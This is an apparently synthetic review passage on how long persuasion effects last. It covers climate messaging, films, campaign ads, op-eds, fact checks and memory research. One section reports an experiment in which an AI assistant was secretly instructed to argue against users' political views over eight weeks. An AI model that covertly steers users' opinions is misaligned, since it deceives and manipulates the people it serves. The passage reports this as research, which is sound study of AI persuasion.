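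Burro and colleagues conclude that the effects had disappeared entirely, but 150 people are too few to be sure. The figure of 11 homes has a margin of error of about 85 in either direction, so as much as 60% of the initial rise could have remained. A true retention ratio of 0.4 would fit both this experiment, which appears to show that nothing lasts, and the six-month one, which appears to show that half does.

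Learning may also not explain all of the initial rise. As a check, the researchers asked how many of 1,000 deaths in Italy in 2018 and 2019 were due to circulatory disease. The readers raised this estimate too, by 41, although they had read nothing about disease. The text may have put them in a gloomier mood, its large numbers may have pulled their guesses upward, or they may have sensed that the researchers wanted higher answers. If the same influences added 41 homes to the main answer, about a quarter of the rise of 156 did not reflect a change in belief about disasters, and there is no reason to expect that part to last.

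The control group became less worried as well. Its average guess about the national risk fell from 350 in the first survey to 254 in the second. Two major floods had hit Italy in September and October 2024, just before the first survey, and the researchers found no disaster of that size in the following months. They suggest that the floods had temporarily made everyone more pessimistic. If so, the effect of the floods was wearing off during the same winter as the effect of the text.

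Some people may have acted before their beliefs faded. Those who had raised their estimates were more likely to say in February that they had asked for an insurance quote, by 3.7 percentage points for every 100 homes they had added to their estimates. They were no more likely to have bought insurance. The link with quotes appears only after the researchers adjust for income, financial literacy and other traits, and the researchers did not randomly assign how much people changed their minds. Readers also showed no greater interest in learning about disaster risks when everyone was offered a link to more information at the end of the first survey. Two readers clicked on it, compared with four people in the control group.

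### Films

All of these texts were short, so a longer or more vivid warning might have a more lasting effect. The best-studied example is *An Inconvenient Truth*, former US vice-president Al Gore's 2006 documentary calling for urgent action on climate change. The psychologist Jessica Nolan (2010) surveyed some cinemagoers before they saw it and others afterwards. Those surveyed afterwards knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. In a second study, Nolan found that viewers' willingness to act did not necessarily lead to action.

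The economist Grant Jacobsen (2011) used sales records instead of surveys to study purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments for projects that cut emissions elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in places within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to places further away. The two sets of places had similar buying patterns at other times, so the rise is less likely to reflect only where the cinemas were. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought an offset because of the film bought one again a year later.

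This result fits the timing view. The payments did not become a habit, but a payment can fund a real cut in emissions even if the buyer loses interest the next month. The result also avoids two weaknesses of the survey experiments, because the buyers spent their own money and had no researcher to please. However, few people bought offsets, so a 50% rise could come from a very small share of the audience.

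A British study followed viewers of another film, *The Age of Stupid* (2009), for longer. The film shows a world in 2055 devastated by climate change. Rachel Howell (2011) surveyed filmgoers before the film, straight afterwards and 10 to 14 weeks later. The film made viewers more concerned, more motivated to act and more confident that they could make a difference, but none of these gains lasted until the third survey. Howell had no control group, and the filmgoers were already more concerned about climate change than the general public, which left little room for a lasting increase.

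The two films give little support to the idea that the effects of a more powerful warning fade more slowly. A feature film can have a larger initial effect than a paragraph and still lose it within months. Films may lead to more action in the meantime, since nobody has shown that a 500-word article makes people buy anything.

### Does climate news fail to last?

Climate change is an unusual test of how long the effects of news coverage last, because it has been in the news since the 1980s. Many participants had already heard both the warnings and the replies to them, so an article could teach them little, and they had an established opinion to go back to. Someone who reads about an unfamiliar danger may have no such opinion, so the first article could have a more lasting effect. These results therefore don't show that news about climate change has no lasting effect, or that news about technologies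 has none.

The Italian experiment is a reason to doubt Coppock's hypothesis that a surprising new fact lasts longer than a reminder. Few people can have held a firm view on how many Italian homes are at risk. The guesses ranged from 0 to all 1,000, and the true figure was more than twice the average guess. Yet two months later, people appear to have returned to their original guesses, which they may have made up on the spot. One possible reason is that everyday experience continues to give people a vague sense that most houses are fine, whereas they saw the 80% figure once. Nothing in everyday experience competes with the share of scientists who accept climate change, which might help that fact to last. But neither experiment was large enough to establish that the two facts faded at different rates.

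The participants also differed from ordinary news readers. They were given the article to read, as in the op-ed experiment, so the initial effect is probably larger than in ordinary life. That need not distort the retention ratio, because closer reading could raise the initial and later effects in the same proportion. The two groups may differ more in what they do after reading. Someone who chooses an article out of interest may discuss it and look for more, which would help the effect last, while a survey participant moves on to the next paid task. But concern also faded among the filmgoers, who had chosen what they watched.

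The samples were not typical of the public either. Deryugina and Shurchkov's sample had a larger share of university graduates than the US population, Burro and colleagues excluded poorer Italians, and Tohidi and colleagues studied only sceptics. The initial effects would probably differ in a more representative group. It is harder to guess how the retention ratio would change, since milder sceptics are easier to persuade but may also be easier to persuade back.

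The evidence for fading is therefore good over weeks and poor over longer periods. Nyhan, Porter and Wood had enough participants to detect a modest remaining effect, but they followed them for a much shorter time than Deryugina and Shurchkov, who had too few participants. To detect the 3.3 points left after six months, an experiment would need 2,600 people at the follow-up. If 57% came back, as in 2013, it would have to start with more than 4,500.

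## How much persuasion survives on other political questions

Studies of other political subjects have sometimes recruited more people than the climate studies did, or waited longer before the last survey. Their results range from no remaining effect a week after television advertisements to a small effect ten months after conversations about government policy. Few of the messages warned about a technology, so these studies are mainly evidence about how persuasion fades in general.

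### A few days: campaign advertisements

In January 2006 Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, began advertising for a primary election in March. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) turned about $2 million of this advertising into an experiment. In 18 of the 20 media markets where Perry advertised, they randomly chose the week the television advertisements began and the amount of airtime. Every day, interviewers asked a new random sample of voters whom they would vote for, without mentioning the advertisements.

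The main advertisement showed Texan landscapes and schools while Perry said how proud he was of the state. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, Perry's standing with voters was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran. Their effect on opinion in the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero. J-PAL puts the cost of the heaviest advertising at less than $5 for each voter persuaded, but the effect had vanished before anyone voted in March.

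Gerber and colleagues compared whole weeks, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted one day or six. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured daily effects by matching records of television advertising in the 2000 US presidential race with interviews of about 12,000 people. Per viewing, advertisements shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the effect of those shown over the previous six weeks. The effect's half-life was about four days in that race and one to two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House of Representatives.

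Hill and colleagues did not choose where the advertisements ran, so other campaigning in the same places might explain part of the effect. That campaigning probably doesn't explain most of it, because presidential advertisements had no detectable effect on people who said they never watched television news.

An effect that halves every four days should shrink to less than a thousandth of its size in six weeks. Yet a small effect of the presidential advertisements was still detectable then, so the decline must have slowed, as it did for the newspaper op-eds. About half of advertising's total effect on Election Day came from the final week, and the other half came from the lingering effects of advertisements from the previous five weeks. This is some support for the accumulation view. However, near the end of the race, the two candidates bought close to 40 viewings per person per day in the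 most contested states, and few campaigners could afford to advertise on that scale.

Hill and colleagues also found the short-lived effects in actual votes. An effect with a half-life of four days can therefore change a decision made within those days, as the timing view assumes.

A warning about a technology is more like an issue advertisement than one for a candidate. Khan reports in *Interest Groups and TV Ads* that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign groups' television ads can shift opinion and teach viewers facts, but doubted that the ads change attitudes for long after they stop. The effects of news about real harm may last longer. Hill and colleagues estimate from another team's graph that the drop in support for the Iraq war after reports of American casualties had a half-life of about 30 days.

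### One week: breaking up technology companies

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on partisan news, two of them about regulating technology companies. In July 2021 the researchers asked Americans which of nine large companies, if any, the government should break up. Before answering, some people in the second experiment read two articles in favour of break-ups, written in the style of MSNBC, a liberal television channel. Others read two articles against break-ups, in the style of the conservative Fox News. Each pair had one article about market power and one about online misinformation. The control group read about grocery shopping. The third experiment used short videos, and its control group watched someone make a fried chicken sandwich. A week later, the researchers repeated the questions without showing the articles or videos again.

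The MSNBC video initially added 0.49 companies to the average person's list. A week later the effect had shrunk to 0.23 companies, or 47% of its original size. The Fox video initially removed 0.31 companies, and a week later its effect had shrunk to 0.11, or 37%, though the later figure was not distinguishable from zero. The articles had less consistent effects, with the MSNBC articles' effect rising from 0.17 to 0.24 companies and the Fox articles' effect falling from 0.21 to nearly zero.

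It is unlikely that one pair of articles became more convincing while the other lost all its influence. Only 38% of the people in the article experiment returned for the second survey, and the later estimates had a margin of error of about 0.2 companies, as large as the effects. The four effects added up to 1.17 companies at first and about 0.58, or half as much, a week later.

The average number of companies people wanted to break up doesn't show who changed their minds. Immediately after the videos, 77% of the control group wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 76% of those who had watched MSNBC and 64% of those who had watched Fox. The MSNBC video apparently led people who already favoured some break-ups to name more companies, but didn't win over opponents of break-ups.

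### Why a test of accumulation needs so many people

In their first experiment, Baum and colleagues tested whether a second article adds to the effect of the first. They surveyed 7,385 Americans about legalising marijuana and gave them an article in each of two weekly surveys. Some people chose their own article, and the rest got one at random from Fox, MSNBC or a source about groceries. Three options in each of two weeks made nine combinations, none with more than 148 people. The 95% range for the effect of two Fox articles ran from about −5 times to almost 6 times the effect of one, so a second article could have multiplied the effect, added nothing or reversed it.

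The researchers calculated how many people an experiment would need to settle the matter. Even if the second article added as much as the first, they would need 36,439 people to test all nine combinations, or 12,146 to test only the three essential ones (no Fox article, one or two). If the second article added less than the first, which they thought more likely, they would need even more people. They concluded that a proper test is beyond the means of most researchers.

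This conclusion depends on how persuasive the article is. The calculation uses the initial effect of the Fox article on marijuana, 0.13 standard deviations. With articles as persuasive as the newspaper op-eds, whose average initial effect was 0.52, the smallest version of the experiment would need only about 800 people. Researchers can therefore test whether the effects of strong messages accumulate, as the five-wave climate experiment did. It is much harder to test the accumulation view's claim about most coverage, that the small effects of ordinary news stories add up over months.

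### Ten days to a month: arguments, articles and a fact check

In 18 survey experiments, Coppock asked people the same questions again about 10 days after they had seen the messages. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained. The share was 93% for research evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime and 15% for statements of what most economists think of a policy. It was no larger for messages with a large initial effect than for messages with a small one.

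The op-ed experiment is one of the 18 experiments behind the 44% average, so that average is not independent support for the idea that half of an op-ed's effect lasts. Coppock gives more weight to more precise results, and the op-ed experiment gets about two fifths of the total weight. The other 17 experiments average about 38%.

The op-ed experiment still provides some of the best evidence for a lasting change. Of its 3,571 participants, 84% came back on day 10 and 69% on day 30, with no clear sign that the op-eds influenced who returned. Coppock and colleagues also checked whether people were repeating their earlier answers or giving the ones they thought the researchers wanted. They showed half of the returning participants a different op-ed on day 10, and this made almost no difference to the results.

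Coppock, Ekins and Kirby ran a second version of the experiment with 2,181 journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, a list of corrections to the original paper, gives the average initial effect in this group as 0.28 standard deviations, about half the effect on the general public. This is a drawback for campaigners who write op-eds to reach politicians directly.

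The effect of a British fact check seems to have faded almost completely in about two weeks. During the 2017 general election campaign, some people claimed that an influx of migrants from the European Union had put the National Health Service under "unprecedented pressure". *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction on 1,841 people. The correction put the extra cost of this immigration at £160 million and the cost of inflation and rising wages at 18 times as much. One group read that it came from an independent fact-checker, another from the left-leaning *Guardian*, and a third from the right-leaning *Daily Telegraph*.

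The three versions initially moved people away from the claim by 0.19, 0.28 and 0.30 points on a five-point scale. An average of 16 days later, just after the election, the effects were −0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Across the three versions, about 10% of the initial effect remained. Horvath and colleagues conclude that the correction did not last and that people returned to their earlier beliefs.

Each of the later figures has a margin of error of about 0.14 points, so any one version could have kept as much as two thirds of its effect. Averaging the three lowers this limit to roughly one half. The correction probably did fade faster than the op-eds, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. The correction was also an unusual case because the claim was prominent in the campaign, and readers could easily have heard it again between the two surveys. As with the Italian disaster figures, giving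 people a specific new fact had little lasting effect.

### Most of a year: conversations with AI

The longest follow-up of a large experiment comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, then had them discuss it by text message with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional fundraisers. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

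In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone the same questions again, and 2,782 people answered, a median of 10 months after their conversation. The effect of talking to an AI model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (range −1.1 to 1.9).

For the AI conversations, the retention ratio is 1.9/12.9, or 0.15. (The published figure is 14%, presumably because the researchers divided before rounding.) If the effect shrank at a constant rate, its half-life is

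h = 10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9/1.9) = 6.93 / 1.92 ≈ 3.6 months

The same formula gives half-lives of 2.0 and 5.1 months at the two ends of the 95% range. All three figures are probably slightly too high, because some participants had waited only five months. The same calculation gives 2.4 months for human persuaders, but their range runs from no remaining effect to a half-life of about five months. The data therefore show that AI persuasion started from a higher level than human persuasion, but not that it fades more slowly.

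The two measurements would fit equally well if the effect fell quickly and then levelled off at a small lasting effect. Suppose that 1.9 points never fade and the other 11 points halve every two weeks. The effect would then be 4.4 points after one month and 2.0 after three, compared with 10.7 and 7.3 under a constant half-life of 3.6 months. Both curves reach 1.9 points at ten months. By 20 months, the effect would still be 1.9 points in the first case but 0.3 in the second.

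If a vote came three months after the conversations, a campaigner would have more than three times as much support left under one curve as under the other. The effects of the op-eds and the presidential advertisements also dropped fast and then levelled off, which makes the quick fall more plausible. Only surveys in the first few months could confirm it.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from people telling researchers what they want to hear (a demand effect). This is a good reason to believe that the 1.9 points that remained reflect real persuasion, but a demand effect could still explain some of the 11 points that faded.

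In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. The AI model's advantage over the fundraisers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4, though the margin of error allows for up to 5 pence. Buying carbon offsets after Al Gore's film did not become a habit either.

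### Message or measurement?

The table lists these results by the length of the follow-up.

| Study | Message | Initial effect | Delay | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Television advertisements for a governor | 4.7 percentage points | 1 week | −0.04 |
| Baum and colleagues | MSNBC video for break-ups | 0.49 companies | 1 week | 0.47 |
| Baum and colleagues | Fox video against break-ups | 0.31 companies | 1 week | 0.37 |
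| Baum and colleagues | MSNBC articles for break-ups | 0.17 companies | 1 week | 1.41 |
| Baum and colleagues | Fox articles against break-ups | 0.21 companies | 1 week | About 0 |
| Coppock | Messages in 18 experiments | Varied | About 10 days | 0.44 |
| Coppock and colleagues | Newspaper op-eds | 0.52 standard deviations | 10 days | 0.52 |
| Horvath and colleagues | Fact check (average of three versions) | 0.26 points out of 5 | 16 days | 0.10 |
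| Coppock and colleagues | Newspaper op-eds | 0.52 standard deviations | 30 days | 0.50 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with a human | 7.3 points out of 100 | 10 months (median) | 0.05 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation with an AI model | 12.9 points out of 100 | 10 months (median) | 0.15 |

Coppock's 18 experiments are the best evidence that how long persuasion lasts depends on the message, because he used roughly the same delay in all of them. The messages whose effects he expected to last longest, mostly because they gave people new information, kept 58% of their effect. The middle group kept 34%, and the group he expected to fade fastest kept 18%. The messages also differed in subject, which could explain some of the gap.

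The choice of question can produce a gap almost as large even when the message is the same. The MSNBC video kept 47% of its effect on the number of companies people wanted to break up, but 78% of its effect on a broader set of questions about technology companies, which the same people answered in the same surveys. For the Fox video, the figures were 37% and 55%. A third measure, the share of people who wanted to break up at least one company, was 13 points lower at first and 2 points lower a week later, so about 15% of that effect remained. Some of this variation is sampling error, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of 20 or 30 points between two studies that asked different questions.

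The delay makes it impossible to tell whether the AI conversations or the op-eds had the longer-lasting effect. If the conversations' effect faded with a constant half-life of 3.6 months, 83% of it would have remained after 30 days, compared with 50% for the op-eds. If it instead dropped quickly and then leveled off, 34% would have remained.

It is also hard to tell whether the Texas advertisements and the op-eds had different results because of their messages or because of how the effects were measured. The advertisements contained few facts, while the op-eds made a detailed argument that took two to four minutes to read. But Gerber and colleagues also asked about a choice between candidates during an election campaign, when voters were hearing from other candidates too. Many of the people they interviewed had probably never seen the advertisements, but that can't explain why the effect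 disappeared within a week.

Climate change is not unusual among these topics. The single climate message that kept 32% of its effect after a week falls between the Texas advertisements and the videos about technology companies.

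## Why some changes last longer than others

Coppock's 18 experiments measured effects after similar delays, yet some messages kept almost all of their effect and others almost none. Researchers have proposed several reasons. People may return to an old opinion because they have forgotten what supported the new one. They may remember that support but later hear the other side. Or one short article may be too little, in which case the effects of longer or more frequent coverage would last longer.

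### What people can still recall

Someone who decides that a technology is dangerous may not remember that conclusion a month later, and if asked again may work out a new answer from whatever comes to mind. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) tested this idea in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* using reviews of imaginary products, which nobody could have had an opinion about beforehand.

Each of 985 people considered three products, such as a restaurant, and guessed how likely a randomly chosen review of each was to be positive. A more accurate guess gave them a better chance of winning $30. With no other information, the sensible guess was 50%. For one product they read a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another they read a story, a single review with six or seven sentences about the customer's experience (stale fish, a rude waiter, a long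 wait). For the third they got no information. The next day they guessed again without seeing the statistic or story again.

Statistics summarizing many reviews moved people's guesses by 20.6 percentage points at first and 5.6 a day later. Stories about one customer's experience, such as a bad evening, moved them by 18.3 points at first and 12.3 a day later, more than twice the remaining effect of the statistics. The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that the effect shrank by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

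The researchers also asked people to write down whatever they remembered. For stories, 61% correctly recalled what kind of information they had read and whether it was favourable, compared with 27% for statistics. Only 7% could give the exact statistic, and between 1% and 2% mentioned the guess they had made the day before. Among people who remembered both the kind of information and its direction, the effects of stories and statistics lasted about equally well. This is good evidence that the gap came from forgetting, because if stories were more convincing, they should have kept an advantage among these people too.

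Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference. When people try to recall something, similar but irrelevant memories make the right one harder to find. The statistic "4 out of 13" is easy to confuse with "9 out of 14", while nothing else in the experiment resembled the stale fish. To test this explanation, the researchers raised the number of products from one to three to six, and the advantage of stories grew. Stories also faded faster when they resembled each other. In another experiment, the researchers asked people who read a statistic to imagine a typical review as well. This did not change their first guess, but more of the statistic's effect remained the next day, even though they had made up the details.

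Emotion seems to have mattered less. People recalled 49% of stories whose details were neither good nor bad, compared with 27% of statistics. They spent longer reading stories than statistics (a median of 42 seconds against 32), but reading time had little to do with how long the effect lasted. The researchers excluded anyone whose guess moved the wrong way after a statistic, which would make the initial effect of statistics look a little too large. But they excluded at most 50 of the 1,035 people who came back, for any reason, so this can't explain a 40-percentage-point gap.

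Applying these rates of fading to news would be a mistake. If stories kept losing 32% of their effect each day, about 2% would remain after ten days, whereas the newspaper op-eds retained 52%. Readers of an op-ed already have opinions about the subject and can connect the argument to things they know, but nobody has any reason to think about an imaginary restaurant again.

The Italian figure of 80% of homes at risk and the British fact check's £160 million were both bare statistics, and their effects on people's beliefs seem to have faded almost completely. The share of climate scientists who agree about global warming was also a statistic, but its effect may have lasted for six months, though the sample was too small to be sure. Coppock's distinction between new information and reminders doesn't explain the difference, because all three statistics gave people new information. How easily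 people could recall the information later might explain it.

A story that people remember can also mislead them. In this experiment, a sample of 13 reviews was better evidence than a single review but had less influence a day later. News coverage that describes one patient harmed by a vaccine may leave a longer-lasting impression than coverage that reports how rarely such harm occurs.

### Reminders

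If people change back because they forget, reminding them should help. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). They studied "inoculation", or warning people that someone may try to mislead them and explaining how, so that they recognise the attempt.

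In the first experiment, 1,825 people took part. Some read a text that warned them about misinformation on the scientific consensus on climate change. Later they read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and estimated how many scientists accept human-caused warming. People who read the petition straight after the text gave estimates 0.74 standard deviations higher than a control group that had read only the petition. For people who read it 8 days later, the difference was 0.38, and for those who waited 29 days it was 0.28. About 52% of the effect was left after 8 days and 38% after 29. (These percentages compare different groups of people, because each person met the petition only once.)

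Another group read the same text again on day 8. On day 29 the difference for this group was 0.48 standard deviations, or 64% of the original effect. The gap between one reading and two was small enough to be due to chance. The second reading clearly improved people's memory of the text, by 0.74 standard deviations on a multiple-choice test.

The fifth experiment tested how much a short video about emotionally manipulative language helped people tell manipulative social media posts from neutral ones. It compared three reminders, all shown on about day 9. One was the original video again. A "threat" video repeated the warning that misinformation is dangerous without explaining how to spot it, and a "memory" video explained how to spot it without the warning. The initial effect was 0.30 standard deviations. The table shows how much of that effect remained on day 29, and how much better each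 reminder group remembered the original video than people who had no reminder.

| Reminder | Effect on day 29 (standard deviations) | Gain in recall (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | – |
| Threat video | 0.26 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Memory video | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Maertens and colleagues conclude that memory is the main reason such effects last. The threat video supports this, since it barely improved either recall or performance. This result also suggests that frightening people again may not renew an old warning, but the video may just have been weak, since it also failed to make people more motivated to resist misinformation.

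The third row of the table is harder to explain. Watching the original video again improved recall at least as much as watching the memory video, but people who rewatched it were barely better at spotting manipulation than people who had no reminder. If only recall mattered, the two video groups should have performed equally well. Perhaps the memory video taught the technique better, or the multiple-choice test measured recall of details that don't help anyone judge a post.

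Format also affected how long the changes lasted. An online game in which players invent their own fake news had one of the largest initial effects, at 0.78 standard deviations, but only about 0.24 remained after nine days. The effect of the text lasted longer, even though playing is a more active way to learn than reading. Maertens and colleagues suggest that this was because the text dealt with one specific claim, which people could easily recognise when they met it again, while the game covered six general techniques.

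The wording of a follow-up question may also affect whether a changed belief appears to last. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* reports that people recall a story more easily when the question resembles it. A reader may remember an article about a cracked reactor when asked about "reactor safety" in one survey, but not when asked about "energy policy" in another. The change in the reader's opinion would then seem to have lasted in the first survey and faded in the second.

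### What people hear next

Even a well-remembered article can lose its influence if people later read a good reply. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe two experiments on the order and timing of competing messages. One was about the Patriot Act, a US counter-terrorism law that supporters said protected against attacks and opponents said threatened civil liberties. Some people received opposing messages together, and others in separate sessions.

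When equally strong opposing messages arrived together, they tended to cancel out. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the messages as they received them had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

Suppose a warning raises support for a law by 6 points and an equally strong reply lowers it by 6. If both appear on the same day, support doesn't change. If the reply comes two weeks later, when only 2 points of the warning's effect remain, support ends up 4 points lower than it was before the warning. The reply's effect also fades, so the result of a vote could depend on which side spoke last.

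Opposition and forgetting are therefore hard to separate, since the later message has more influence partly because people have forgotten the earlier one. The climate experiment by Nyhan, Porter and Wood measured the two separately, which most panel experiments can't do because opposing news also reaches the control group. Opposing news makes an effect fade only if it changes the readers' beliefs more than the control group's, as misinformation about the scientific consensus on climate change did.

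Repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people with strong opposing views. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two small experiments with people who accepted climate science. Participants saw a series of claims for eight seconds each and, fifteen minutes later, rated how true those claims and some new ones were. They rated the claims they had seen before as truer by roughly half a point on a six-point scale, whichever side the claims supported. The usual explanation is that familiar claims are easier to read, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Participants still rated the scientists' claims as truer overall. Fifteen minutes is too short to show whether the effect lasts, but the result suggests that sceptics gain as much from repetition as campaigners do.

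### A month of television

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much more news than any op-ed contains. Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022) describes how they recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers, who watched an average of 14 hours of the channel's evening programmes a week. In September 2020, they offered about 40% of these viewers, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks, or more than 20 hours. The researchers paid them only if they passed quizzes on the programmes. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in an interview in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the viewers averaged 12.4 correct answers out of 15.

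That month, CNN reported heavily on the Covid-19 pandemic and voting by post, while Fox concentrated on racial protests. Three days after the payments ended, the people who had watched CNN were much less likely than the control group to rate Fox's main subjects as important. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, the CNN viewers were 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by post. Their rating of President Trump fell by about 3 points, but there was no effect on how they voted in November.

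These changes are modest for 20 hours of television, but the viewers were committed Republicans who distrusted CNN. The researchers had thought these viewers might reject everything they saw. According to a summary of the published version, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the result is evidence that people learn from hostile sources if they watch for long enough.

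Lempinen reports that two months later the viewers had returned almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions. Kalla was more cautious and said in Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, but that many of the effects appeared to have gone. Either way, a month of daily news did not produce a large and obvious lasting change.

Broockman and Kalla's account of partisan news fits the opposition explanation. They argue that regular viewing "replenishes" people's loyalties, so a viewer who goes back to Fox hears the old arguments again. But forgetting alone would produce the same result. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to pay some people to watch neither channel after the month ended. Both groups also got a great deal of new information about voting by post from the presidential election, which took place before the final survey.

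### A large dose of evidence

In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues presented all their information in a single session. They recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the November 2024 US election. Half studied about 24 short lessons on election security, with diagrams, space for notes and an AI tutor to answer questions. Each lesson ended with a quiz, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers but not for changing their minds. The control group took a similar course on the three branches of government.

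Earlier experiments with brief corrections had mostly failed to increase Republicans' trust in elections. This course raised it by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised their belief that the 2020 election had been fair by 10.9 points. Those who scored higher on a final test had also changed their minds more, as one would expect if learning was responsible. (The researchers did not assign how much each person learned, so the link could have another cause.)

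Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the effects were 3.6 and 3.4 points. These were 38% and 32% of the initial effects, which implies half-lives of eight to ten days. The true percentages may be a little higher, because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original opinion. The election result may also have shrunk the effects by giving Republicans in the control group a reason to trust the count.

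The title calls this change durable, and it is clearly different from zero, but the share of the initial effect that lasted is ordinary. If 35% is left after 14 days, a constant rate of fading implies that about 47% was left after ten, close to the 44% average in Coppock's 18 experiments, most of which used a short text. This evidence suggests that a large amount of information makes the initial effect bigger without making it fade more slowly. A third of a big effect can still be worth having, but most of the course's benefit came from changing minds that shorter messages had not changed at all.

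### Eight weeks of passing mentions

Repetition might work better if it were spread over months, as news coverage is. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, come close to testing this, using a chatbot instead of a newspaper. They built an AI assistant that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks for 12 weeks. It behaved normally for the first four weeks. Over the next eight, it secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They instructed it to do so only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs.

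After eight weeks of the secret campaign, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% range from about zero to 0.07. Another group used an ordinary version of the assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. Their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations. The secret campaign shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21.

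This may be weaker evidence against the idea that small effects add up than it looks, because few people in the experiment received many messages. Across 92,308 sessions, 40% of those assigned to the persuasive assistant never saw basic income mentioned. The average was three conversations that mentioned it when the assistant argued in favour and fewer than two when it argued against. After five weeks, only a third had seen any mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant's home page to raise the number.

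Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who encountered the message, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is less persuasive than a discussion, and timing may also explain part of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while people in the other group might have last seen basic income mentioned weeks earlier. Seven weekly surveys found no sign of a growing effect, though each asked only one question and could have missed a very small one.

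In a side experiment before the main campaign, Velez and colleagues paid all participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them an especially favourable view of it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, 0.101, or 60% of the effect, remained, which implies a half-life of about four weeks, but the margin of error is wide.

For news coverage, the main lesson is that counting articles is a poor way to measure how often people have received a message.

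### A model of repeated coverage

Simple arithmetic shows what repetition can achieve under different assumptions. Suppose that each month's coverage raises the share of people who support a law by 2 percentage points, and that half of any effect survives to the next month. If each month adds a points and a share r survives, the total just after the nth month's coverage is

C(n) = a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

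As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total effect levels off at a/(1 − r), which here is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 points. From then on, each month's coverage only replaces what has faded since the previous month. The effect on support moves between 4 points just after the coverage and 2 points just before the next. When the coverage stops, the effect halves every month, so almost nothing is left within half a year, whether the campaign lasted six months or ten years.

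Now suppose that 0.2 of each 2 points never fades, while the other 1.8 halves every month as before. If L is the lasting remainder from each exposure, the total becomes

C(n) = Ln + (a − L)(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

The second part still levels off at 3.6 points (1.8/0.5), but the first part grows by 0.2 points every month as long as the coverage continues. The table compares the two cases.

| Months of coverage | No remainder: just after the last coverage | No remainder: a year later | Remainder of 0.2: just after the last coverage | Remainder of 0.2: a year later |
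|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 12.0 |

For the first few months, a campaign whose effects fade completely is hard to tell apart from one that leaves a tenth of each effect behind. In the second campaign, the lasting part equals the temporary part after 18 months, and after five years it is three times as large as the first campaign's effect could ever be. A campaigner should save money for the weeks before a vote if effects fade completely, but steady coverage over several years does much more if even a tenth of each effect lasts.

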